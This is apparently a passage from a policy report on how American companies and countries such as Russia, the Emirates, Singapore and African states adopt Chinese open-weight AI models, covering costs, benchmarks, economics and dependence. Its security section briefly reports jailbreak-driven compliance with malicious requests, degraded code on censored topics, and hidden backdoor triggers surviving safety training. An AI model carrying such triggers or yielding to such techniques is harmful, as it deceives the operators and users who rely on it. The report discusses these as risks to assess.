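Airbnb's customer-service assistant uses 13 models, which the company tuned on tens of thousands of past conversations, according to Constellation Research's *Airbnb*. One is Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "very good" and "also fast and cheap", according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told lawmakers it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

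By early 2026 the assistant was resolving more than 40 percent of customers' enquiries, up from about a third in the previous quarter. Chesky told investors that cost per booking had fallen by about 10 percent in a year, Customer Experience Dive reported. Outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to Qwen, because the other models do part of the work. Airbnb also wrote on its technology blog that a small fine-tuned model, labelled E2B, matched leading closed models on a classification task at 1 percent of the cost. Google uses that label for small versions of Gemma, its open-weight family, so this saving probably came from an American model.

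DoorDash uses a much wider range. It told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs, so the total could be as little as $125,000. In July 2026 its co-founder Andy Fang said that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026).

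DoorDash's published tests of AI code review had more mixed results. The company uses one model, the scout, to flag suspicious passages in its programmers' proposed changes, and a second, the reviewer, to investigate them. It tested different pairs of models on 105 past changes. Its production system used two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 as scout and Opus 4.8 as reviewer. Replacing Sonnet with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cut the cost of each review by 40 percent, from $3.91 to $2.35. The share of real problems found, weighted by severity, fell from 54 to 46 percent. However, the pair with Kimi found 29 of the 40 critical problems, while the production system found 25.

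The best pair overall was Kimi and Anthropic's Fable 5, which together found 65 percent of problems at $3.81 a review. DoorDash did not pair Fable with a Sonnet scout, so it is unclear how much Kimi contributed to that result. In this design, the Chinese model takes over the cheaper half of the job, and DoorDash still buys the other half from Anthropic.

Anysphere went furthest in changing a Chinese model. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a programming model for Cursor, without naming the model it was built on. An independent developer identified the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot then congratulated Anysphere and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Moonshot may therefore have earned money from Composer, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash said they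 had paid Chinese developers nothing.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token (Cursor Research Team, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*). To choose a base model, Cursor tested candidates on programming knowledge, tracking a program's state and predicting the company's own code. It also considered how efficiently each one ran.

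They then trained Kimi further on a large collection of text, mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. Later training used passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects. A short final phase used specific coding tasks.

The Cursor team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at each of many realistic programming jobs, inside simulated copies of Cursor. It earned rewards for code that was correct, concise and well organised, and lost some for taking too long over easy jobs. As in DeepSeek's GRPO, the software compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group, but the Cursor team left out the division by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1.00 and the last earns 0.99, DeepSeek's formula gives the last attempt an advantage of −3.87, a heavy penalty for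 a trivial difference, while subtracting the average alone gives −0.009.

The scores below are percentages from the Cursor team's report. They come from Cursor's own tests, except the Opus 4.6 score on Terminal-Bench, which the team took from the public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
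| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer's largest gain over Kimi K2.5 is on CursorBench, which Anysphere built from its own engineers' work and resembles what Composer was trained on. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may be close to zero, because Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 using its own set-up.

The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi model. It costs less than a dollar per CursorBench task, compared with up to eleven dollars for its competitors, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anysphere said 85 percent of the computing budget went to its own additional training. If the other 15 percent is what Moonshot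 spent on Kimi K2.5, downloading the model saved Anysphere that share of the budget. Anysphere also didn't have to collect trillions of tokens of general text or risk a failed training run.

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, relied on Kimi only briefly. It announced that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train future models in the data centres of SpaceX, which later bought the company. Anysphere then began training a model from scratch, similar in size to the leading closed models, with ten to twenty times the computing power used for earlier Composer models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

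### How much American companies use Chinese models

Nobody has a full count of the American companies building on Chinese models, because a company that downloads the weights doesn't have to tell anyone. The available figures measure different things and range from 6 to about 60 percent.

The chairmen put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Quartz (2026) and Fortune (2026) give figures for OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending.

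| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading website for open models (Bot Mutiny) | 41% Chinese over a year | Whether anyone used the model, and in which country |
| Tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter (Quartz) | More than 30% Chinese in every week from early February to early July 2026 | Use bought directly from developers or run on a company's own servers |
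| The same measure (Fortune) | 58% Chinese in mid-July 2026 | The same |
| Ramp customers buying AI that pay for platforms offering open models (Fortune) | 6.1% in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January | Which models they used, and firms that host models themselves |

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Some servers download the same files again every time they start, which inflates the count, but a single downloaded copy could handle all of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries.

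OpenRouter records actual use, but its customers are unusual in that they go there to compare models and switch between them. It also handles only a small part of the market. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts its fee at about 5 percent, which means customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through it. OpenAI alone took in several times that in 2025. The published figures also disagree. Quartz reported that Chinese models' weekly share of American companies' use peaked at 46 percent in the period up to early July, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of that month.

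Cheap models also look more important when use is measured in tokens rather than spending. Fortune reported that Anthropic supplies about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half of the spending. Ramp's figure instead understates the use of open models such as Qwen, because a company that runs them on rented servers pays an ordinary cloud bill.

The investor Martin Casado estimated that 80 percent of American start-ups that pitch to investors with open-weight models use Chinese ones. People also quote the figure as if it covered all American start-ups, but Memorandum explains that it covers only this much smaller group. Together, the figures suggest that American software developers who choose mainly on price use Chinese models for a large share of their work, while most American spending still goes to closed American models.

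### Cheaper AI and lost sales

On one reading, the United States gets useful technology from this trade almost for nothing. Its companies can automate more work for the same money, which should widen the American lead in using AI. The chairmen think the loss outweighs this benefit, because the sales that fund American research go elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes a risk that the leading American models become expensive niche products.

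A company's research helps other companies that work on similar technology, because they learn from it, but hurts those that sell similar products, because they lose customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these two effects by measuring how much American companies' patents overlapped in technical field and, separately, how much their sales overlapped by industry. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on related technology but mostly sold different products, whereas IBM and Apple both sold personal computers. The economists also used changes in research tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects.

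The knowledge effect was much larger. An extra $100 of research returned about $21 a year to the company that paid for it and about $55 to the economy as a whole. The company's return includes sales taken from other companies, which cancel out in the figure for the whole economy.

Those numbers don't apply directly to Kimi or Qwen, because the economists studied companies within one country. When a Chinese developer takes a customer from an American one, the loss falls on the United States. But with free weights, unlike an ordinary import, the Chinese developer may not receive the money either. Suppose DoorDash stops spending $100 on a closed American model and instead spends $25 to run a Chinese one on an American company's servers. That saving is within the 60 to 90 percent range an OpenRouter analyst described to Quartz. The American developer loses $100 in sales, DoorDash keeps $75 and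 the server company receives $25. All the money stays in the United States, but the American developer has less to spend on its next model. If DoorDash used Moonshot's own service instead, the $25 would go to China.

The real harm to the United States is therefore a possible loss of future research, and its size depends on how many sales American developers lose. They have clearly lost some. The start-up Lindy reportedly replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's, and every job that a Cursor user gives to Composer might otherwise have gone to Claude or GPT. But in the Ramp data, OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated business spending in July 2026. Some of the cheap use is also probably new, since a company may summarise all its support calls only if the price is low. So far there is little sign that lost sales have slowed American research, although the rapid growth on OpenRouter could change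 this.

There is also some evidence that American companies learn from Chinese releases. Before training Composer 2, the Cursor team used a small Qwen model to test whether more training on code would improve the results of reinforcement learning, and found that it did. The team also used DeepSeek's published software to move data between chips. A few months later, Cursor was training its own large model. This experience must have helped, as did SpaceX's computers. Some of the knowledge also flows back to China, because the team published its method, which Moonshot can read.

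The chairmen object that much of China's progress came from distilling American models. If so, American developers are losing customers to products they unwillingly helped make, which strengthens the case for protecting closed models. But the distillation would not reduce what Airbnb or DoorDash gains from using the Chinese models.

### Why wide use might matter more

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a reason to care more about Airbnb's costs than about Anthropic's sales. Ding argues that the technologies that matter most, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, raise productivity in almost every industry over decades. In his account, the country that spreads them most widely gains the most, not the one that dominates the newest industries, as is commonly thought. To spread them, a country needs many competent engineers, and universities that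 stay in contact with industry, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American factories' wide use of machine tools and standard parts, and to new technical colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Contrary to what many people expected, it did not overtake the United States, because the United States used computers across more of its economy and trained far more software engineers.

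If Ding is right, a Chinese model that makes AI affordable for American hospitals, insurers and machine shops strengthens the United States, even if OpenAI loses some revenue. The government should then worry mainly about whether those organisations employ people who can adapt and check a model. Barring the organisations from using the cheapest models could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which Ding considers decisive.

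The theory supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because Chinese companies can download the same weights. The American lead in use grows only if American companies get more out of them. American companies do have the advantage of being able to use services from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer them in China. DoorDash, for example, can combine Kimi with Fable 5. Nobody has measured whether this advantage makes American companies more productive than Chinese ones.

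The American examples also come from companies that already employ many excellent programmers and would have used AI anyway. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told Al Jazeera that Chinese models appeal mostly to young companies short of money, many of which will not survive (*China's AI is quietly making big inroads in Silicon Valley*, 2025). Ding's argument depends on ordinary businesses across the economy, and there is little evidence about them.

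Ding's three cases also involved technologies that improved slowly enough for other countries to catch up in using them. If the best AI models greatly speed up research on the next ones, a short lead at the frontier could grow before wide use has had the decades it needs to make a difference. In that case, the leading laboratories' revenue would matter more than Ding's theory implies.

### Dependence and security

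The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and pass it on inside another product. Composer 2 supports this point, since Cursor's customers did not know at first that they were using Kimi.

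Replacing a model looks much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers. DoorDash estimated that one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash was answering questions from Congress, so it had a reason to sound flexible. Still, Anysphere moved towards its own model within months, which suggests that a skilled company can stop relying on a Chinese model, though one with few engineers might find it harder.

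There is good evidence that China wants to create dependence. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who said the country's approach combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, some new licences require large companies to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says China is using state money to eliminate competition.

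Open weights make it difficult for a seller that has driven out its competitors to raise prices, because existing copies keep working and any hosting company can offer them. But China could withhold the next model. An American company's system would then slowly become outdated, and the company would have to switch to whatever alternative existed. The damage would depend on how far behind American open-weight models were at that point.

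The security risks depend heavily on how a company uses the model. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee listed censorship, weak safeguards and exposure of customers' data as risks. The letter limits the risk of data exposure to companies that send requests to a remote service. The chairmen later accepted that running a model on American servers substantially reduces this risk, and Chesky has said that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data.

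The letter's evidence on safeguards is stronger. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common techniques for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Such compliance matters for a public chatbot, but very little for a system that summarises support calls. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government censors. The committees assumed that Qwen has the same fault because it falls under the same Chinese rules, but they cited no test of it. The fault would be serious in a coding tool such as Cursor, and Anysphere's extra training may or may not have removed it.

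A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in certain circumstances. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, 2024) showed that such behaviour can survive later safety training, so fine-tuning a downloaded model is not guaranteed to remove it. The committees asked Airbnb whether it had checked its models for such triggers. They have published no example of a deliberate trigger in a Chinese model. That is somewhat reassuring for a holiday-rental company, but much less so for the operator of an electricity grid, where a single failure could do great harm.

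The chairmen's main proposals roughly follow this difference. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, and would create an "AI bill of materials" to tell buyers which models a product contains. They do not propose a general ban for private companies, and their first recommendation is to build American alternatives. In July they had already acknowledged that companies choose these models for good practical reasons (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

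### American open-weight models

Several American organisations already publish open-weight models. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, has committed $26 billion over five years to open-source AI through its Nemotron programme, according to Tunguz. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes OLMo 3, which Tunguz reports matched Qwen 3 in mathematics with a sixth of the training data. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has released Inkling. Meta and Amazon also publish weights.

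None of these has caught up with the best Chinese models. The chairmen cite a recent independent ranking in which the highest American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's data, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. The United States could clearly do better, since its closed models are ahead of both. But a company that sells access to its best model would lose customers by giving the weights away, as *Open Sourcing GPTs* predicts.

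The shortfall matters more for some jobs than for others. Airbnb's E2B test suggests that a small American model may be good enough for sorting messages or summarising calls. Anysphere, however, needed a very large base model, and gpt-oss has about a ninth as many weights as Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 would have been a closer substitute, and it scored higher than Kimi on CursorBench before any further training, but its developer, Z.ai, is also Chinese.

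The US government could close the gap by paying American laboratories to publish stronger models. American companies would then have an alternative to Chinese models, and it would hurt them less if China stopped publishing. But Moonshot and the Chinese military could use the new weights too. As with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, China would gain much only if the new models were well ahead of its own. In that case, the United States would be giving up part of its frontier lead in exchange for wider and safer use at home.

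## Countries without a leading laboratory: Russia, the Emirates, Singapore and Africa

Open weights are worth more to users who cannot get American AI services than to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which use Chinese models but could buy any American service instead. A Russian bank cannot buy from OpenAI or Anthropic because neither offers its services in Russia, and a small charity in Kenya may not be able to afford them. Such users benefit only if they can put the weights to use, which depends on money, chips and skilled people. Russia has good programmers but few advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and can buy American chips, while Singapore is rich and skilled but small. Many African countries are short of money, chips and trained engineers.

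### Russia

The United States and its allies stopped selling advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Since then, Russia's best-known AI developers have all drawn on foreign open-weight models, though in different ways.

T-Bank, an online bank, starts from Alibaba's weights. It built its first large model, *T-pro-it-1.0*, by training Qwen 2.5 on another 140 billion tokens, mainly Russian text with some English. That was less than 1 percent of the roughly 18 trillion tokens Alibaba had used. When Alibaba released Qwen3, T-Bank switched to it. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes adapting Qwen3's token list to include more pieces of Russian words, which makes the model faster in Russian, much as extra Chinese tokens had helped LLaMA. T-Bank reports that a later version, *T-pro-it-2.1*, scores nine percentage points higher than 2.0 at following instructions and uses external software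 about as well as a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The bank's smaller model, *T-lite-it-2.1*, starts from Qwen3-8B.

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, did more retraining. For Alice AI LLM, launched in October 2025, it started from open-source weights and then trained the model fully on its own data, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. The model is a mixture of experts with hundreds of billions of weights. If Yandex kept the original model's size, that model was probably Chinese, because Meta's Llama 4 was the only prominent American open model of that kind and size at the time.

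Yandex says a cheaper version, Alice AI LLM Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56 percent of business tasks. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) lists win rates of 73 percent in dialogues, 66 percent in summaries and 61 percent in searches through files. All three exceed the overall figure, so Flash must win less than 56 percent of the remaining tasks. GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so even a clear win over it would be weak evidence about the frontier gap.

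Sber, Russia's largest bank, copied the design of DeepSeek V3 but says in its repository for *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that it trained the models from scratch "without relying on foreign base weights". The architecture in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* closely follows V3's, with the same memory-saving multi-head latent attention. It uses 36 billion of its 702 billion weights for each token, while V3 uses 37 billion of 671 billion. The difference in total size supports Sber's claim that it trained its own weights, as a difference in size also supported 01.AI's.

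Sber published the following scores for its base models and DeepSeek's on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in the model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*:

| Base model | Total weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 | 700 billion | 79.9 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 430 billion | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 685 billion | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 88.7 |

Sber told IT Brief UK that its new model comes close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures while being much more compact. The MMLU scores support this, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash is even smaller and scores higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 85 in July 2024, which would put Sber roughly two years behind on this one old test. Sber's earlier results are also a reason for caution. In *Import AI 417* (June 2025), Clark found that Sber's open models scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and thought the scores Sber claimed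 for its closed models were wildly high. On one programming test, the open model got 38 percent and the closed one about 87.

Sber improved its score by five points while cutting the number of weights by more than a third, which takes engineers who understand the design. It can therefore keep developing its model without another Chinese release, although future DeepSeek papers would help. T-Bank depends more on Chinese releases. Its staff have learned to retrain and speed up a model, but each new generation of T-pro has so far come only after a new generation of Qwen.

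It is harder to say what the chip shortage prevents. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's models, says few large models have been built specifically for Russian, mainly because of the computing power required. That would be true of most languages even without sanctions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, and training another model with as many weights used per token on as much text would take similar computing power. Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. Nvidia's older A100 chips do not directly support FP8 calculations, so Sber must have obtained some newer hardware. Sanctions evidently have not stopped a rich Russian bank from training such a model, but they probably limit how many experiments it can run first and how much larger the model can be.

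Sanctions on chips also do not stop Russians from using foreign models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's share of the Russian market at 43 percent, though Microsoft has limited data on Russia. If Alibaba had never published Qwen, T-Bank could have started from Llama, which is as easy to download in Russia as in the United States. Alibaba's release probably gave the bank a model that was somewhat better in Russian and saved it a few months, but Russia would have had such models without it.

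### The United Arab Emirates

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They built it on Qwen2.5 and said it matched or beat much larger models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

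K2 Think's developers first trained the Qwen model on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had for R1. When someone asks a question, a second model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and the system picks the best. The system runs on unusually large chips from the American company Cerebras, which produce its long answers quickly.

The model card for *K2 Think* reports scores of 90.8 percent on AIME 2024, the American mathematics competition, and 71.1 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond. Eight months earlier, DeepSeek had trained the same Qwen base on answers from R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent. If the scores were comparable, the team in Abu Dhabi would have added a great deal, and its model would be about as good at science as the full R1, which has twenty times as many weights.

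K2 Think's scores are not quite comparable with its competitors'. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich pointed out that K2 Think had chosen from three answers with another model's help, while its competitors had been allowed one. They also found that about half the problems in one of its mathematics tests, Omni-MATH-Hard, were in its training data. When they ran the model themselves, it was good for its size but did not match the larger ones. The first objection matters more to a buyer, because picking from three answers takes about three times as much computing power per question, and DeepSeek's or OpenAI's model would probably improve too with the same help. The second mainly undermines the score on that one test.

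The university soon replaced the Qwen base with one it had trained itself. In January 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on the new base, K2-V2. It published the training data and code along with the weights. MBZUAI's *K2* claims that the new base outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model of about the same size from September 2024, and approaches the much larger Qwen3-235B. For V2 the university also removed questions that appeared in its main tests, which answers one of the criticisms from Zurich.

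Few countries have replaced a borrowed base model so fast, but the Emirates probably did not learn how to do it from Qwen. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published its own Falcon models in 2023, and MBZUAI had helped to train an earlier K2 before it adapted Qwen. Qwen was a good model for testing the reasoning recipe while the new base was being prepared. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* says the team then used the same basic recipe for the larger model.

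The university calls V2 "fully sovereign". That is fair for the weights, since no foreign company can withhold the next version. But some of the science questions in its training came from a dataset that Nvidia had published, and the chips are American. The US government can refuse export licences for chips, but not for a file that MBZUAI already has. The Emirates ended their dependence on a Chinese laboratory quickly and easily, but they cannot do the same with American hardware.

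### Singapore and Switzerland

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, began its SEA-LION project in 2023 by training small models from scratch for Southeast Asian languages, which the leading models handled badly. It then switched to adapting foreign models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents two adapted versions, one built on Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights and one built on Google's Gemma with 9 billion.

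AI Singapore's team chose Gemma 2 partly because its token list had more entries for the languages they wanted, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. They also wanted a small model because many users in the region cannot run a large one. They trained Gemma 2 further on 200 billion tokens of regional text.

Computer Weekly reported that the next generation of SEA-LION combined AI Singapore's data with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore kept its other suppliers, and its *SEA-LION v4* collection has versions built on Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the Gemma 3 version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and ranked first for Tamil and Filipino, and fourth of 55 models overall, on the SEA-HELM tests of Southeast Asian languages. The Qwen version ranked first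 among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights.

Singapore's contribution to that ranking is unclear. AI CERTs gives the Qwen version an overall score of 60.82 and says that AI Singapore trained it on 100 billion tokens covering seven languages. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in more than a hundred languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. A leaderboard rank doesn't show the gain from the extra training, which is the difference between 60.82 and the score of the unmodified Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore also designed SEA-HELM, so the tests cover what its staff care about. That makes them useful to a ministry in Jakarta, but an outside test would be better evidence of the improvement.

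For its newer *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore kept Qwen3.6's token list and relied on post-training, the last and cheapest stage. Each time the base model improves, a regional team has less to add. AI Singapore keeps its regional text, tests and staff when it changes base models, and can apply them to whichever model is best that year. It can adapt models and switch suppliers, and has apparently decided that making its own base model is not worth the money.

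Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it from scratch on a public supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, and published the data and methods. They excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use their content.

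Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses, so the total for the larger Apertus is:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same calculation for DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Swiss used nearly twice as much computation and got a model clearly weaker than V3 in mathematics and programming. Some of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which achieves more per operation, and some from the data the Swiss chose to exclude. The rest probably comes from DeepSeek's greater experience. A country that wants a model it can fully inspect and rebuild has to accept a similar disadvantage, at least on its first attempt.

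Apertus has also benefited Singapore, which adapted it. But Hugging Face counted only about 300 recent downloads of the Singaporean version based on the small Apertus model, compared with about 1,300 for the version based on Qwen3-32B. Both figures are tiny, but they suggest that most users want the better model and care little where it comes from.

### When a supplier stops publishing

Both T-Bank and AI Singapore have relied on Alibaba, which has been withholding the weights of its best models. By the time it launched Qwen3.7-Max in 2026, Alibaba was keeping the weights of that model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus private and publishing those of less capable models such as Qwen3.6-27B, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. AI Singapore built version 4.5 of its own model on Qwen3.6-27B. Its users therefore depend on what Alibaba chooses to release, and how far that lags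 behind Alibaba's best models depends on what suits Alibaba's sales.

Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the Chinese government's support, which has helped open models considerably, may not continue either. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, national models and American companies' systems built on those weights would gradually become outdated. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a country that can switch to American models would initially fall back by about that much. Singapore has shown that it can switch. T-Bank has not had to, though its engineers could presumably apply the same methods to Gemma.

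This reassurance is weakest for smaller models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish very large models, which need racks of expensive chips. A team with one or two graphics cards has far fewer suppliers, chiefly Alibaba and Google, which make their money from other businesses and could lose interest in releasing small models. In a July 2026 brief, Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to manage their dependence on others instead of aiming for complete self-sufficiency. For a country like Singapore, that would mean testing at least two possible base models, as Singapore already does.

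### African countries

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The company attributes the difference to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and to partnerships in which Huawei and others promoted DeepSeek and built it into telephone companies' services.

Most of this has little to do with open weights. Someone in Lagos who uses DeepSeek's chatbot sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, as with a closed model, and could still do so if the company had not released the weights. Open weights matter when a telephone company or cloud provider runs the model itself, or when somebody adapts it. Microsoft's remark that open-source AI can extend Chinese influence comes from a competitor that sells AI services and owns part of OpenAI, but the downloadable weights and the free app do both help DeepSeek's reputation.

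Some African organisations adapt openly released weights. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, trained a version of Meta's Llama in Swahili to help answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers. Sunbird AI in Uganda built its Sunflower models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Qwen3 to cover about thirty Ugandan languages. Nigeria's government and the start-up Awarri adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. None of these groups could plausibly have trained such a model from scratch, so they depend more on the releases than Sber or MBZUAI do. Sunbird and Awarri also serve languages that an American company has little commercial reason to prioritise.

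Sunbird's smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on a single graphics card. Renting a large card around the clock at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, which is modest for a ministry but may equal the salaries of several nurses at a rural clinic. Renting abroad avoids local power cuts, but it requires payment in dollars and sends patients' messages out of the country, which defeats part of the purpose of having the weights.

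Language data is harder to buy. The developers who adapted LLaMA to Chinese could draw on the Chinese internet, but most Ugandan languages have very little text online, so a Ugandan team has to collect recordings, translations and printed books. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* cites Malawi as a country where language holds back AI use. It finds that fewer than one person in ten uses AI in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

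Many people cannot use any model at all. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* names poor connectivity, weak management and a lack of skills as further obstacles. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap "small AI" for particular tasks and local languages, and leave frontier models to others. Open weights suit that advice well. Services that work by text message, like Jacaranda's, also reach people with a basic phone and no internet.

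Whether these projects leave a lasting ability depends on who does the work. Sunbird's engineers now have data and tests they can reuse with the next base model, whoever publishes it. This puts them in a position similar to AI Singapore's, with much less money. A telephone company that offers a DeepSeek chatbot through a Huawei partnership has bought a product, and will need Huawei or DeepSeek again when it wants a better one. Adoption statistics count both kinds of user alike.

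### Whether poor countries are catching up in use

Microsoft publishes the only figures that cover most countries. In the table below, the first three periods come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the fourth comes from its next report, as cited by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The percentages are shares of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The Global North is roughly the rich industrial countries, and the Global South is the rest. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

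| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide is widening, and in percentage points it is. The ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. Neither measure shows poor countries catching up. A gap in percentage points almost always widens while a technology is young and spreading at similar rates everywhere, and it closes only when the leaders run out of new users.

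Open models may still have helped these countries. The series starts in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek had already published R1 and Llama was two years old, so it has no earlier period without open models for comparison. The gap might have grown faster without free Chinese models, and the high use of DeepSeek in Africa is some reason to think so.

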